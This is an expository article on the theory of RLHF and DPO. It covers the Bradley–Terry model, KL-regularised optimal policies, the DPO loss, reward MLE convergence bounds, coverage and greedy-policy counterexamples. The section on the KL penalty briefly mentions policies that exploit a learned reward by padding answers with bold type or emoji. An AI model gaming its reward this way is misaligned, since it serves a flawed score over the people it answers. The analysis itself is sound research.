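# Theoretical guarantees for RLHF and DPO: consistency, sample efficiency and the gap between loss minimisers and optimal policies

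## Learning from comparisons as a contextual bandit, and what a guarantee says

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model on people's judgements about its answers. Usually, a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. There are two ways to train the model on these choices. The older method first fits a numerical score, the reward, that accounts for the choices, then adjusts the model so that its answers score highly without moving the model far from where it started. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), skips the separate reward and fits the model to the choices in one step.

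Theorists studying these methods assume that people's choices come from a hidden reward. They then ask whether the procedure finds the model that is best by that reward, and how many comparisons it needs. They have proved both positive and negative results, nearly all of which start from the same small piece of mathematics.

### Prompts, responses and a hidden reward

The standard setting is a contextual bandit, a one-step decision problem. Each prompt $x$ is drawn independently from a distribution $\rho$, and the model produces a response $y$ with a reward $r^*(x,y)$ that nobody observes. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) justifies this setting with the example of InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model whose labellers ranked responses based only on the current prompt.

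A policy $\pi(y\mid x)$ assigns a probability to each response $y$ given a prompt $x$, so a language model is a policy. Tuning starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model after supervised training on good example answers.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example of a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered Jacob Zuma, while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. The learner receives this comparison as a triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$ of the prompt, the winner and the loser, which does not record how much better the winner was.

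The link between these labels and the hidden reward is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of a win depend on the difference in reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

With equal rewards the choice is a coin toss. A response that is ahead by 1 wins about 73% of the time, and one that is ahead by 2 wins about 88% of the time. (The Plackett–Luce model extends this to rankings of more than two responses.)

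The formula depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves the probability of every comparison unchanged. No number of comparisons can therefore reveal whether the best answer to one prompt is better than the best answer to another. Theorists deal with this by convention. Zhu and colleagues, who study rewards that are linear in known features, require the entries of the parameter vector to sum to zero. The scale of the rewards, however, can be learned from enough labels, because doubling all the rewards would turn a 73% preference into an 88% one.

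Given $n$ comparisons and a class $\mathcal R$ of candidate rewards, the reward MLE (maximum-likelihood estimate) is the candidate that makes the observed choices most probable:

$$\hat r = \arg\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

For a linear reward, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. In a language model, the features come from the network's internal representation of the prompt and response. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

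### The KL penalty and the policy that solves it

The second stage of two-stage RLHF needs a policy that scores well on the reward. Simply maximising the fitted reward is risky, because the comparisons cover a tiny fraction of possible responses and the fit may be badly wrong elsewhere. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, mention policies that fill their answers with bold type or emoji because the learned reward happens to favour them. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the reference policy, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

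$$J(\pi) = \mathbb E_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\, r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\mid x)\Big],$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\mid x) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference. Many theory papers write $\eta$ for $1/\beta$, so a *small* $\eta$ means a strong penalty. The optimal policy, $\pi^*$, is the policy that maximises $J$ when the formula uses the true reward $r^*$.

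This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Take one prompt and move the reward inside the logarithm:

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\mid x) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Let $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ be its sum, and define

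$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The right-hand side then equals $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r\mid x)$. Only the KL term depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi = \pi_r$. So the best policy is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ and then normalised. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) states the same result and gives the value this policy attains, $\beta\log Z(x)$ for each prompt. The paper also assumes that the reference policy gives every response some probability. If a response has zero probability under the reference policy, the penalty for using it is infinite, whatever its reward.

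Take one prompt with three responses and $\beta = 1$:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.53 |

The fourth column sums to $Z \approx 2.79$, and dividing it by $Z$ gives the last column. C has the highest reward, yet the optimal policy chooses it only about half the time. With $\beta = 10$, the optimal policy stays close to the reference, at about (0.46, 0.31, 0.23); with $\beta = 0.1$, it almost always chooses C. Adding a constant to all three rewards would multiply every entry in the fourth column by the same factor, which cancels on division. The optimal policy therefore does not depend on this constant, which comparisons cannot determine.

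### Suboptimality is a KL divergence

The suboptimality of a policy is its shortfall from the best attainable value, $J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)$. The derivation above has already done the work of computing it. With the true reward in place, every policy satisfies

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb E_{x\sim\rho}\big[\beta\log Z(x)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\mid x)\big].$$

For $\pi = \pi^*$ the last term vanishes. Subtracting the two cases gives

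$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\mid x)\big].$$

Zhao and colleagues use this identity to prove a lower bound on the number of samples. The identity is exact and holds for any policy, whatever procedure produced it.

In the example, the optimal value is $\log 2.79 \approx 1.03$. The reference policy has an average reward of 0.7 and no penalty, so it falls short by 0.33. A policy that always answers C has a reward of 2 but a penalty of $\log 5 \approx 1.61$, which leaves 0.39 and a shortfall of 0.64. Under the penalised objective, always giving the best response is therefore worse than not tuning. Without the penalty, the same policy would be optimal. Zhu and colleagues measure suboptimality by true reward alone, so their numbers are not directly comparable with those for the penalised objective.

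The identity also shows how errors in the fitted reward affect suboptimality. Suppose the fitted reward is right about A and B but overrates C by 1. The resulting policy is about (0.09, 0.15, 0.75), with suboptimality 0.107. Halving the error to 0.5 lowers the suboptimality to 0.030, a reduction of nearly three quarters. This curvature is the source of the faster rates that some theorems obtain under a KL penalty.

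### From the solution to the DPO loss

Knowing the formula for $\pi_r$ is not the same as being able to compute it. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, far too many to enumerate, so two-stage RLHF approximates the optimum with reinforcement learning, typically an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Rafailov and colleagues read the formula backwards instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of its own optimal policy:

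$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt but not on the response. Put this expression, for the true reward, into the Bradley–Terry model, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\log w(y_1) - \beta\log w(y_2)\big), \qquad w(y) = \pi^*(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

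What remains is a formula for people's choices that contains two policies and no reward. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ by a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, take the negative log-likelihood of the observed choices, and the result is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}\right).$$

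This is the reward MLE with the implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of $r$. Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward currently misranks. In the three-response example, the optimal policy has implicit rewards of about −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. These are the true rewards 0, 1 and 2, each shifted down by $\log Z$, so the differences between them are unchanged.

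Rafailov and colleagues prove that the change of variables rules out no rewards, up to a prompt-dependent constant, provided the reference policy gives every response positive probability and the policy can be any distribution. Among rewards that differ only by such a constant, exactly one has the implicit form. A real network cannot represent every distribution, and some of the later counterexamples to DPO rely on this limitation.

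### The terms of a guarantee

An estimator is consistent if it converges to the truth, however slowly, as the number of comparisons grows. Sample complexity, which measures the speed, is the number of comparisons that suffices to bring suboptimality below a chosen $\varepsilon$, usually with probability at least $1-\delta$. Its dependence on $\varepsilon$ matters a lot in practice. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a requirement that grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$ includes a factor of 10,000, while one that grows like $1/\varepsilon$ includes a factor of 100. The bounds also grow with the size of the model class, typically with the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate every member. For linear rewards, that logarithm is roughly proportional to the number of features.

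Nearly every positive theorem assumes realisability, meaning that the class the learner searches contains the true object. If it doesn't, the class is misspecified. The true object is the reward in two-stage RLHF and the optimal policy in DPO. These assumptions differ because a simple reward can have an optimal policy that a given network cannot express.

Coverage describes how well the compared responses represent the ones a policy would produce. For data drawn from the reference policy, *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measures it by the largest value of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Single-policy coverage takes this ratio for the optimal policy only. In the example the maximum is at response C, where $0.53/0.2 \approx 2.6$. All-policy coverage takes the largest ratio over all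 candidate policies, which is $1/0.2 = 5$ if "always answer C" is a candidate. The gap is small with three responses but can be much larger when responses are long. If each token (a word or a piece of one) in a 100-token response has reference probability one half, the whole response has probability $2^{-100}$, and a policy that always gives that response has a ratio of about $10^{30}$.

The penalty bounds the single-policy ratio. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then $Z(x)\ge 1$ and the ratio is at most $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original DPO experiments, this bound is still about 22,000. Zhao and colleagues also use a finer measure of how far two candidate rewards can differ on a response when they nearly match on the data. With a good feature map, this measure can be moderate even where the density ratio is very large.

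All of this concerns offline learning, where the dataset is fixed before training starts. A learner with such data can protect itself by pessimism, scoring uncertain responses low. An online learner chooses which responses to compare as it goes, and it has a reason to do the opposite: optimism scores uncertain responses high so that the learner gathers data about them. Greedy sampling does neither, and simply draws responses from the policy that is optimal for the current reward estimate. The usual yardstick for online learning is regret, the suboptimality summed over all $T$ rounds:

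$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\big).$$

A learner that never moved from the reference policy in the example would have a regret of about 327 after 1,000 rounds. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, the average suboptimality per round tends to zero.

### A minimised loss, a recovered reward and an optimal policy

Three separate claims are easy to conflate: that training minimised the loss, that the method learned what people want, and that the model now behaves optimally. Each step from one to the next needs its own argument.

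Minimising the loss can leave some rewards undetermined, because the loss depends only on the comparisons in the dataset. Suppose the dataset for the three-response prompt contains unlimited comparisons of A with B but none that involve C. The loss is minimised whenever B's reward exceeds A's by 1, whether C's reward is 2 or −40. DPO's loss likewise leaves the probability of C undetermined. Neural network training may also fail to reach the minimum. Most theorems assume this problem does not arise. In *Sharp Analysis*, for example, Zhao and colleagues assume an oracle that returns the exact solution of the penalised problem for any reward.

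Recovering the reward, in turn, may not yield an optimal policy, depending on the sense in which it is recovered. Zhu and colleagues prove that the reward MLE converges, but in a norm that weights each direction of error by how much the comparisons probed it. They then construct problems where the policy that picks the response with the highest fitted reward is, on average, at least 0.1 below the best one at every sample size above one. This can happen because an error that barely shows in the comparison data may affect the reward of the response the policy chooses.

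The implication can also fail in the other direction, so a claim of optimality needs to specify the objective. Without a penalty, a policy is optimal if it always picks the best response. In the example, estimated rewards of (0, 0.1, 0.2) are enough to identify that response, although they understate every gap tenfold. Under the penalised objective with $\beta = 1$, the same estimates give the policy (0.46, 0.31, 0.23), whose suboptimality of 0.27 is only slightly better than the reference policy's 0.33.

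The case for DPO rests on two claims. The first is that the minimiser of the loss has the right implicit reward, and the second is that a policy with the right implicit reward is the optimal policy. The algebra above proves the second claim, but whether the first holds depends on the data and the policy class. Rafailov and colleagues claim consistency only "under suitable assumption of the preference data distribution", and much of the later theory is about which assumptions are suitable.

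### What the bandit view leaves out

A language model does not choose a response in one go. It writes token by token, and Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write the probability of a response as a product over its $T$ tokens:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t},x).$$

The bandit view treats that whole product as the probability of a single action. This does not change the optimum when the reward applies to the finished response, because any distribution over complete responses factorises in this way. But it hides how hard the problem is. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ responses of length 100, so a bound that grows with the number of actions is useless for language, and a useful bound has to depend on the size of the model class instead. The bandit view also does not address which tokens made a response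 good or bad.

Conversation is a more serious omission, because the user's next message depends on the model's last one. A clarifying question that looks unhelpful by itself may lead to a much better answer two turns later. The general framework is the Markov decision process, in which each action influences the next state and the learner maximises the sum of rewards. A contextual bandit is the special case with one step. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists DPO among the algorithms for single-turn problems and treats multi-turn problems separately. However, Zhu and colleagues extend their convergence result and their pessimistic method to processes with many steps, with labels that compare whole trajectories.

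## Convergence theorems for the fitted reward

The reward MLE converges to the true reward, at a known rate, on comparisons like those in its data. Zhu and colleagues prove the central theorem for rewards that are linear in known features, $r^*(x,y)=\langle\theta^*,\phi(x,y)\rangle$. The vector $\phi(x,y)$ has $d$ entries and stays fixed, and the learner estimates only $\theta^*$. Write $z_i$ for the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in comparison $i$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the MLE $\hat\theta$ satisfies

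$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma}\ \le\ C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}},\qquad \Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_iz_i^\top,$$

where $C$ is a universal constant and $\gamma$ depends on how large the rewards can be.

The norm on the left is the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward gaps over the pairs that people compared. This is because $\|v\|_\Sigma^2$ is the average of $\langle v,z_i\rangle^2$ over the dataset for any vector $v$, and $\langle\hat\theta-\theta^*,z_i\rangle$ is the error in the fitted reward gap for pair $i$. Halving the root-mean-square error takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features doubles the number needed. High confidence requires few extra comparisons. With 4,096 features and $\delta=0.05$, the term $\log(1/\delta)$ adds only about 3 to the 4,096 contributed by the features.

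### Why the bound holds

Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the average negative log-likelihood, and start at the true parameter. The gradient there is

$$\nabla\ell(\theta^*)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(o_i-p_i)\,z_i,$$

where $o_i$ is 1 if the first response won and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is its true probability of winning. Each $o_i-p_i$ has mean zero, so the gradient is an average of $n$ independent noise terms. Its expected squared length, in the norm given by $\Sigma^{-1}$, is at most $d/(4n)$. A concentration inequality turns this into a bound of order $(d+\log(1/\delta))/n$ that holds with probability $1-\delta$.

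The next step is to bound the curvature of the loss from below. The second derivative of the loss along a direction $v$ is the average of $\sigma'(\langle\theta,z_i\rangle)\,\langle v,z_i\rangle^2$. If the slope $\sigma'$ of the logistic function never falls below $\gamma$, this average is at least $\gamma\|v\|_\Sigma^2$. The loss therefore curves upward in every direction $v$ for which at least one $\langle v,z_i\rangle$ is nonzero.

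Now put the two together. Let $\Delta=\hat\theta-\theta^*$. The MLE has a loss no higher than the truth does, which gives

$$\tfrac12\gamma\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2\ \le\ -\langle\nabla\ell(\theta^*),\Delta\rangle\ \le\ \|\nabla\ell(\theta^*)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\,\|\Delta\|_\Sigma .$$

Dividing by $\|\Delta\|_\Sigma$ shows that the error is at most $2/\gamma$ times the length of the gradient, which proves the theorem. If the optimiser stops within $\epsilon$ of the minimum loss, the same argument gives a bound with an extra term that depends on $\epsilon$.

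The proof requires a bounded parameter set because the logistic curve flattens out for large rewards. Without a bound, the MLE may not exist. For example, a response whose true reward is 2 higher than its rival's has a 28% chance of winning all ten of ten comparisons. If it does, the likelihood keeps rising as the fitted gap goes to infinity. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove similarly that, for graded labels such as "slightly better", the unregularised loss has an unbounded set of solutions if some solution orders all the training examples correctly.

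### Directions that the comparisons miss

If a direction $v$ is orthogonal to every $z_i$, then $\|v\|_\Sigma=0$ and the theorem allows any error along it. (In that case Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity to $\Sigma$, and a matching term to the bound, to keep the algebra valid. This does not supply the missing information.)

Rare comparisons cause a milder version of the same problem. If 999 of 1,000 comparisons for the three-response prompt from the previous section compare A with B and one compares B with C, the squared norm is 0.999 times the squared error in the A–B gap plus 0.001 times the squared error in the B–C gap. A norm of 0.1 limits the first error to 0.1 but allows the second to reach 3.2. More comparisons of A with B do not help, since they shrink the weight on the B–C error as fast as they shrink the squared bound. But if a fixed share $q$ of the comparisons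 involves C, the B–C error falls like $1/\sqrt{qn}$.

The data can determine the gap between two responses' scores without comparing them directly. For a single prompt where each response has its own score, Zhu and colleagues point out that $\Sigma$ is the Laplacian matrix of a graph whose edges join compared responses. If the graph is connected, the data determine every gap, so comparing A with B and B with C is enough to determine the gap between A and C. Shared features also allow comparisons on one prompt to inform scores on another, but only as far as the linear form is right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, likewise notes that the values of reward models in general are extrapolations away from the labelled data.

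### What a wide range of rewards costs

The factor $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the reward gaps that the model class permits. The slope at a gap of $z$ is $1/(2+e^{z}+e^{-z})$, which is 0.25 at zero and falls off exponentially. If feature vectors have length at most $L$ and parameter vectors have length at most $B$, no reward exceeds $LB$ in size. The lemma as printed has

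$$\gamma=\frac{1}{2+\exp(-LB)+\exp(LB)}.$$

Raising $LB$ from 1 to 5 lowers $\gamma$ from 0.20 to 0.0066. Because the bound depends on $\gamma^2n$, the same guarantee then requires about 875 times as many comparisons.

However, the printed exponent is too small. It should be $2LB$, because two rewards between $-LB$ and $LB$ can differ by that much. The proof in the paper's appendix and the paper's theorem for rankings split into pairs both give $2LB$. With that exponent, the factor is about 5.3 million. The factor is even larger for comparisons of whole trajectories, because the exponent also grows with the number of steps.

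These figures describe the guarantee, and the MLE usually does much better. The proof is wasteful in two places. It gives every pair the slope of the most lopsided pair that the class allows. It also treats every label as equally noisy, although a lopsided comparison has an almost certain outcome: the variance of a label is $p(1-p)$, which is exactly the slope. Large-sample theory takes both facts into account. In the form that Liu and colleagues review,

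$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)\ \to\ N(0,\,I^{-1}),\qquad I=\text{average of }\ \sigma'(\langle\theta^*,z_i\rangle)\,z_iz_i^\top .$$

The matrix $I$ is the Fisher information per comparison, so the mean squared error over the compared pairs is at most about $d/(\gamma n)$, with one factor of $\gamma$ instead of two. Raising $LB$ from 1 to 5 multiplies this bound by about 30 with the printed exponent and about 2,300 with the corrected one.

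Some of this cost is real, as the simplest case shows. Suppose people compare one pair of responses 400 times, and the large-sample formula gives a 95% interval for the reward gap:

| True gap | Win rate | Expected losses in 400 | Slope | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 200 | 0.25 | ±0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 48 | 0.105 | ±0.30 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.7 | 0.0066 | ±1.2 |

In the last row, nearly all the information about the size of the gap comes from two or three upsets, and no analysis of the MLE can change that. The normal approximation is also unreliable with so few upsets. A sharper analysis can remove the factor only if the compared pairs are not lopsided, or if it measures something other than error in the reward.

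Finite-sample theorems for more general classes often keep an exponential factor. In *Sharp Analysis*, the number of comparisons Zhao and colleagues require is proportional to $e^{B}$, where $B$ is now the largest possible reward. They attribute this factor to the non-linearity of the logistic link and describe it as common in the RLHF literature.

### Reward classes that are not linear

The exponential factor disappears if the error is measured in predicted win probabilities instead of rewards. A result for general reward classes in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows this. It considers a finite class of $N$ candidate rewards, with values between 0 and 1, that contains the true reward.

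The argument compares each candidate's likelihood with that of the truth. Every label favours the truth on average, by an amount that grows with the squared difference between the two predicted win probabilities. If a candidate's squared differences sum to $S$ over the dataset, the chance that it nevertheless fits the labels at least as well as the truth is at most about $e^{-S/2}$. There are $N$ candidates, so with probability $1-\delta$ none with $S$ above a constant times $\log(N/\delta)$ will manage it. The MLE does fit at least as well as the truth, by definition. Its own $S$ must therefore be below that level:

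$$\sum_{i=1}^n(\hat p_i-p_i)^2\ \le\ c\,\log(N/\delta).$$

Nothing here depends on the range of the rewards. The range enters when the theorem converts probabilities back into rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, the logistic slope is at least $1/(2e)\approx0.18$, so squared errors in reward gaps are at most $(2e)^2\approx30$ times the squared errors in probabilities. (Wu and colleagues print $2e$ where the argument gives its square. The rate is the same.) If the comparisons come independently from a fixed pair of policies, a similar bound holds for fresh comparisons from those policies:

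$$\mathbb E\Big[\big((\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2))-(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2))\big)^2\Big]\ \le\ \frac{C\log(N/\delta)}{n}.$$

Because $N$ appears inside a logarithm, the guarantee remains useful for large classes. With $\delta=0.05$, going from a million candidates to a trillion raises $\log(N/\delta)$ from 17 to 31. For infinite classes, the size of an approximating set replaces $N$, and for linear rewards this recovers the rate of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithmic terms.

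The theorem covers neural reward models in principle, because the proof requires neither linearity nor a convex loss, but its bound is too loose to be of much use for them. A network with 7 billion 16-bit parameters can represent so many functions that $\log N$ is about 78 billion, far more than the number of comparisons anyone collects. A useful bound would require a proof that training only reaches a much smaller class. The theorem also requires the exact maximiser of the likelihood, which Zhao and colleagues assume an oracle can supply.

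### Rankings of more than two responses

Labellers often rank $K$ responses at once. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller first picks one of the $K$ responses, each with probability proportional to $\exp(\text{reward})$, then picks from the remaining responses in the same way until all are ranked. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, the ranking C, B, A has probability $0.665\times0.731\approx0.49$.

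Zhu and colleagues analyse two estimators for such data. The full-ranking MLE maximises the probability of the whole ranking. The other, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, splits each ranking into its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and fits them as if they were independent comparisons. The pairs are in fact dependent, since C over B and B over A imply C over A, but the split estimator still converges. Under Plackett–Luce, each pair taken alone follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the true reward minimises the expected loss on every pair, and hence on their sum.

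The full-ranking MLE and the split estimator are both asymptotically normal, but the full-ranking MLE has the smaller variance because the split estimator ignores the dependence between pairs. The finite-sample bounds seem to favour the split estimator, since only the bound for the full-ranking MLE contains a factor of $K^4$ under the square root, which is 6,561 for nine responses. Zhu and colleagues attribute this difference to a loose analysis.

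If all $K$ responses to a prompt have equal rewards and each has its own score, splitting each ranking into pairs increases the large-sample variance by only about 6% for $K=4$ and 14% for $K=9$, and by no more than a third for any $K$. Zhu and colleagues also ran simulations with between 10 and 500 samples, drawing features and parameters from a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution. Both estimators converged, but the full-ranking MLE had lower error, and the gap was wider for nine responses than for four. Splitting is therefore a tolerable shortcut for estimation when data is plentiful. It is riskier for error bars, because a program that treats the 36 pairs from a nine-response ranking as independent comparisons will use the wrong variance.

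### Confidence intervals for rewards

Asymptotic normality gives an interval for any reward gap. For a pair with feature difference $z$, the 95% interval is

$$\langle\hat\theta,z\rangle\ \pm\ 1.96\sqrt{z^\top\hat I^{-1}z\,/\,n},$$

where $\hat I$ is the Fisher information at the estimate. The interval is wide for a pair whose feature difference points in a direction that few comparisons probed, so it reports the coverage problem that a single estimate hides. Statisticians have long had such intervals for fixed lists of items, such as teams in a league. Liu and colleagues explain why language models are harder: the reward is a function of prompt and response, and the model keeps generating responses that no one has compared.

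*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) extends the theory to annotators who differ in how closely their choices follow the reward. Liu and colleagues describe a common model of this, which multiplies the reward gap by a number for each annotator. Because the reward and this number are both unknown and are multiplied together, the loss is no longer convex in the two jointly. The 2025 paper estimates both with an iterative algorithm and proves that the result has the same limiting distribution as the exact MLE, if the number of iterations grows suitably with the number of comparisons. This is stronger than a guarantee that assumes an oracle, because it applies to an estimate that can be computed.

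The price is wider intervals. Write $\kappa$ for the annotator parameters. The information about the reward parameters drops from $I_{\theta\theta}$ to

$$I_{\theta\theta}-I_{\theta\kappa}I_{\kappa\kappa}^{-1}I_{\kappa\theta}.$$

The subtracted term reflects an ambiguity. A 95% vote for one response could come from a large reward gap, or from a modest gap judged by very careful annotators.

### Fixed features, independent labels and one shared reward

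All the intervals above assume fixed features. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT's developers trained the features along with the reward, and leave valid confidence bounds for slowly changing features as an open question. Liu and colleagues raise a related doubt about methods that choose comparisons by their Fisher information. These methods often rely on a local approximation to the reward model whose quality is not well understood for deep networks.

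The assumption that labels are independent also fails easily. If one person labels hundreds of pairs, that person's quirks appear in all of them, and the effective sample size is smaller than $n$. Adaptive data collection also breaks the proof of the linear bound, because the proof treats the feature differences as given and they now depend on earlier labels. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for example, describes a system that chooses which responses to compare using upper and lower confidence bounds on a learned reward. Online learning theory has other tools for adaptive data, but Liu and colleagues regard inference under adaptive collection and differing annotators as largely open.

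The assumption of one shared reward matters most, because without it the MLE may converge to a value that nobody wants to estimate. Suppose half of the annotators see a reward gap of 3 in favour of a response and the other half see a gap of 1 against it. The average gap is 1, but the pooled win rate is 61%, so the fitted gap converges to 0.45, which matches neither group's view nor the average. If the first group supplies three quarters of the labels, the limit is about 1.3. More data makes the estimate more precise without changing what it estimates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the pooled reward as a score that reflects an aggregation rule set by the sampling scheme, the label model and the loss.

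One response is to stop assuming a single reward. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives each type of person their own parameter vector over shared, known features, and studies whether a model can infer a new person's reward from a few of their comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model then only has to hold within each type. But each vector still has $d$ entries, and a few comparisons cannot determine thousands of entries unless the types share a lot of structure.

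## Offline theorems for the policy trained on a fitted reward

The convergence theorems bound the fitted reward's average error over the pairs that people compared. A policy trained on that reward produces responses in different proportions from those in the comparison data, because training favours responses with the highest fitted reward. A response can have a high fitted reward either because it is good or because the fit overestimates its reward.

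The greedy policy always picks the response with the highest fitted reward. When a prompt has many responses, that response is usually overrated. Suppose 1,000 responses have true reward 0, and their estimates have independent, unbiased errors with standard deviation 0.5. The highest of these estimates will be about 1.6 on average. If another response has true reward 1 and no estimation error, the greedy policy will almost never choose it. Most theorems about the greedy policy leave out the KL penalty, so suboptimality here means lost true reward.

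### Four responses and one unlucky comparison

The loss of at least 0.1 that Zhu and colleagues prove for the greedy policy at every sample size above one comes from an example with a single prompt, four responses and the true parameter $\theta^*=(-1,\,0.1,\,0.9)$. (The third feature is always zero, and the third entry only makes the parameters sum to zero.)

| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward after an upset |
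|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | about 1.5 |
| $a_2$ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | about 1.4 |
| $a_3$ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | about 0.1 |

The dataset has $n-1$ comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ and one comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$. Although $a_3$ is better than $a_2$ by 1, it loses that comparison with probability 27%. If it loses, the likelihood keeps rising with the first parameter, so the MLE increases that parameter until the parameter vector reaches its maximum length of 2. The fitted value is then about 1.4 instead of −1, and the greedy policy picks $a_1$ or $a_2$, which loses at least 1 compared with $a_4$. The average loss is therefore about 0.27 when $n$ is large. The theorem gives 0.1 because its proof includes an extra factor of one half.

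The sampling design in this theorem changes with $n$, because the comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$ makes up a share $1/n$ of the data. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the consistency of the MLE, although its wording, "a sampling distribution" that works for every $n$, seems to. For a fixed design, the MLE is consistent if the compared pairs link all the responses, as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) recall in *Iterative Data Smoothing*. The greedy policy then converges too. For example, if 1% of 10,000 comparisons were between $a_2$ and $a_3$, the chance that $a_2$ won at least half of them would be less than one in 100,000.

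So the theorem applies to datasets of any size in which some comparison that matters is very rare, not to one problem as data accumulate. Language data plausibly look like this, because a larger dataset also brings new prompts and new kinds of response, many of which appear about once.

### Overfitting on rare pairs

*Iterative Data Smoothing* uses a similar example to explain why the test loss of a reward model often gets worse after one pass through the data. Three responses have rewards 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares response 1 with response 2 a thousand times and with response 3 once. The unconstrained MLE makes the fitted gap between responses 1 and 3 infinite, whichever of them wins the single comparison. Response 3 wins with probability 27%, in which case the gap has the wrong sign and the greedy policy picks response 3.

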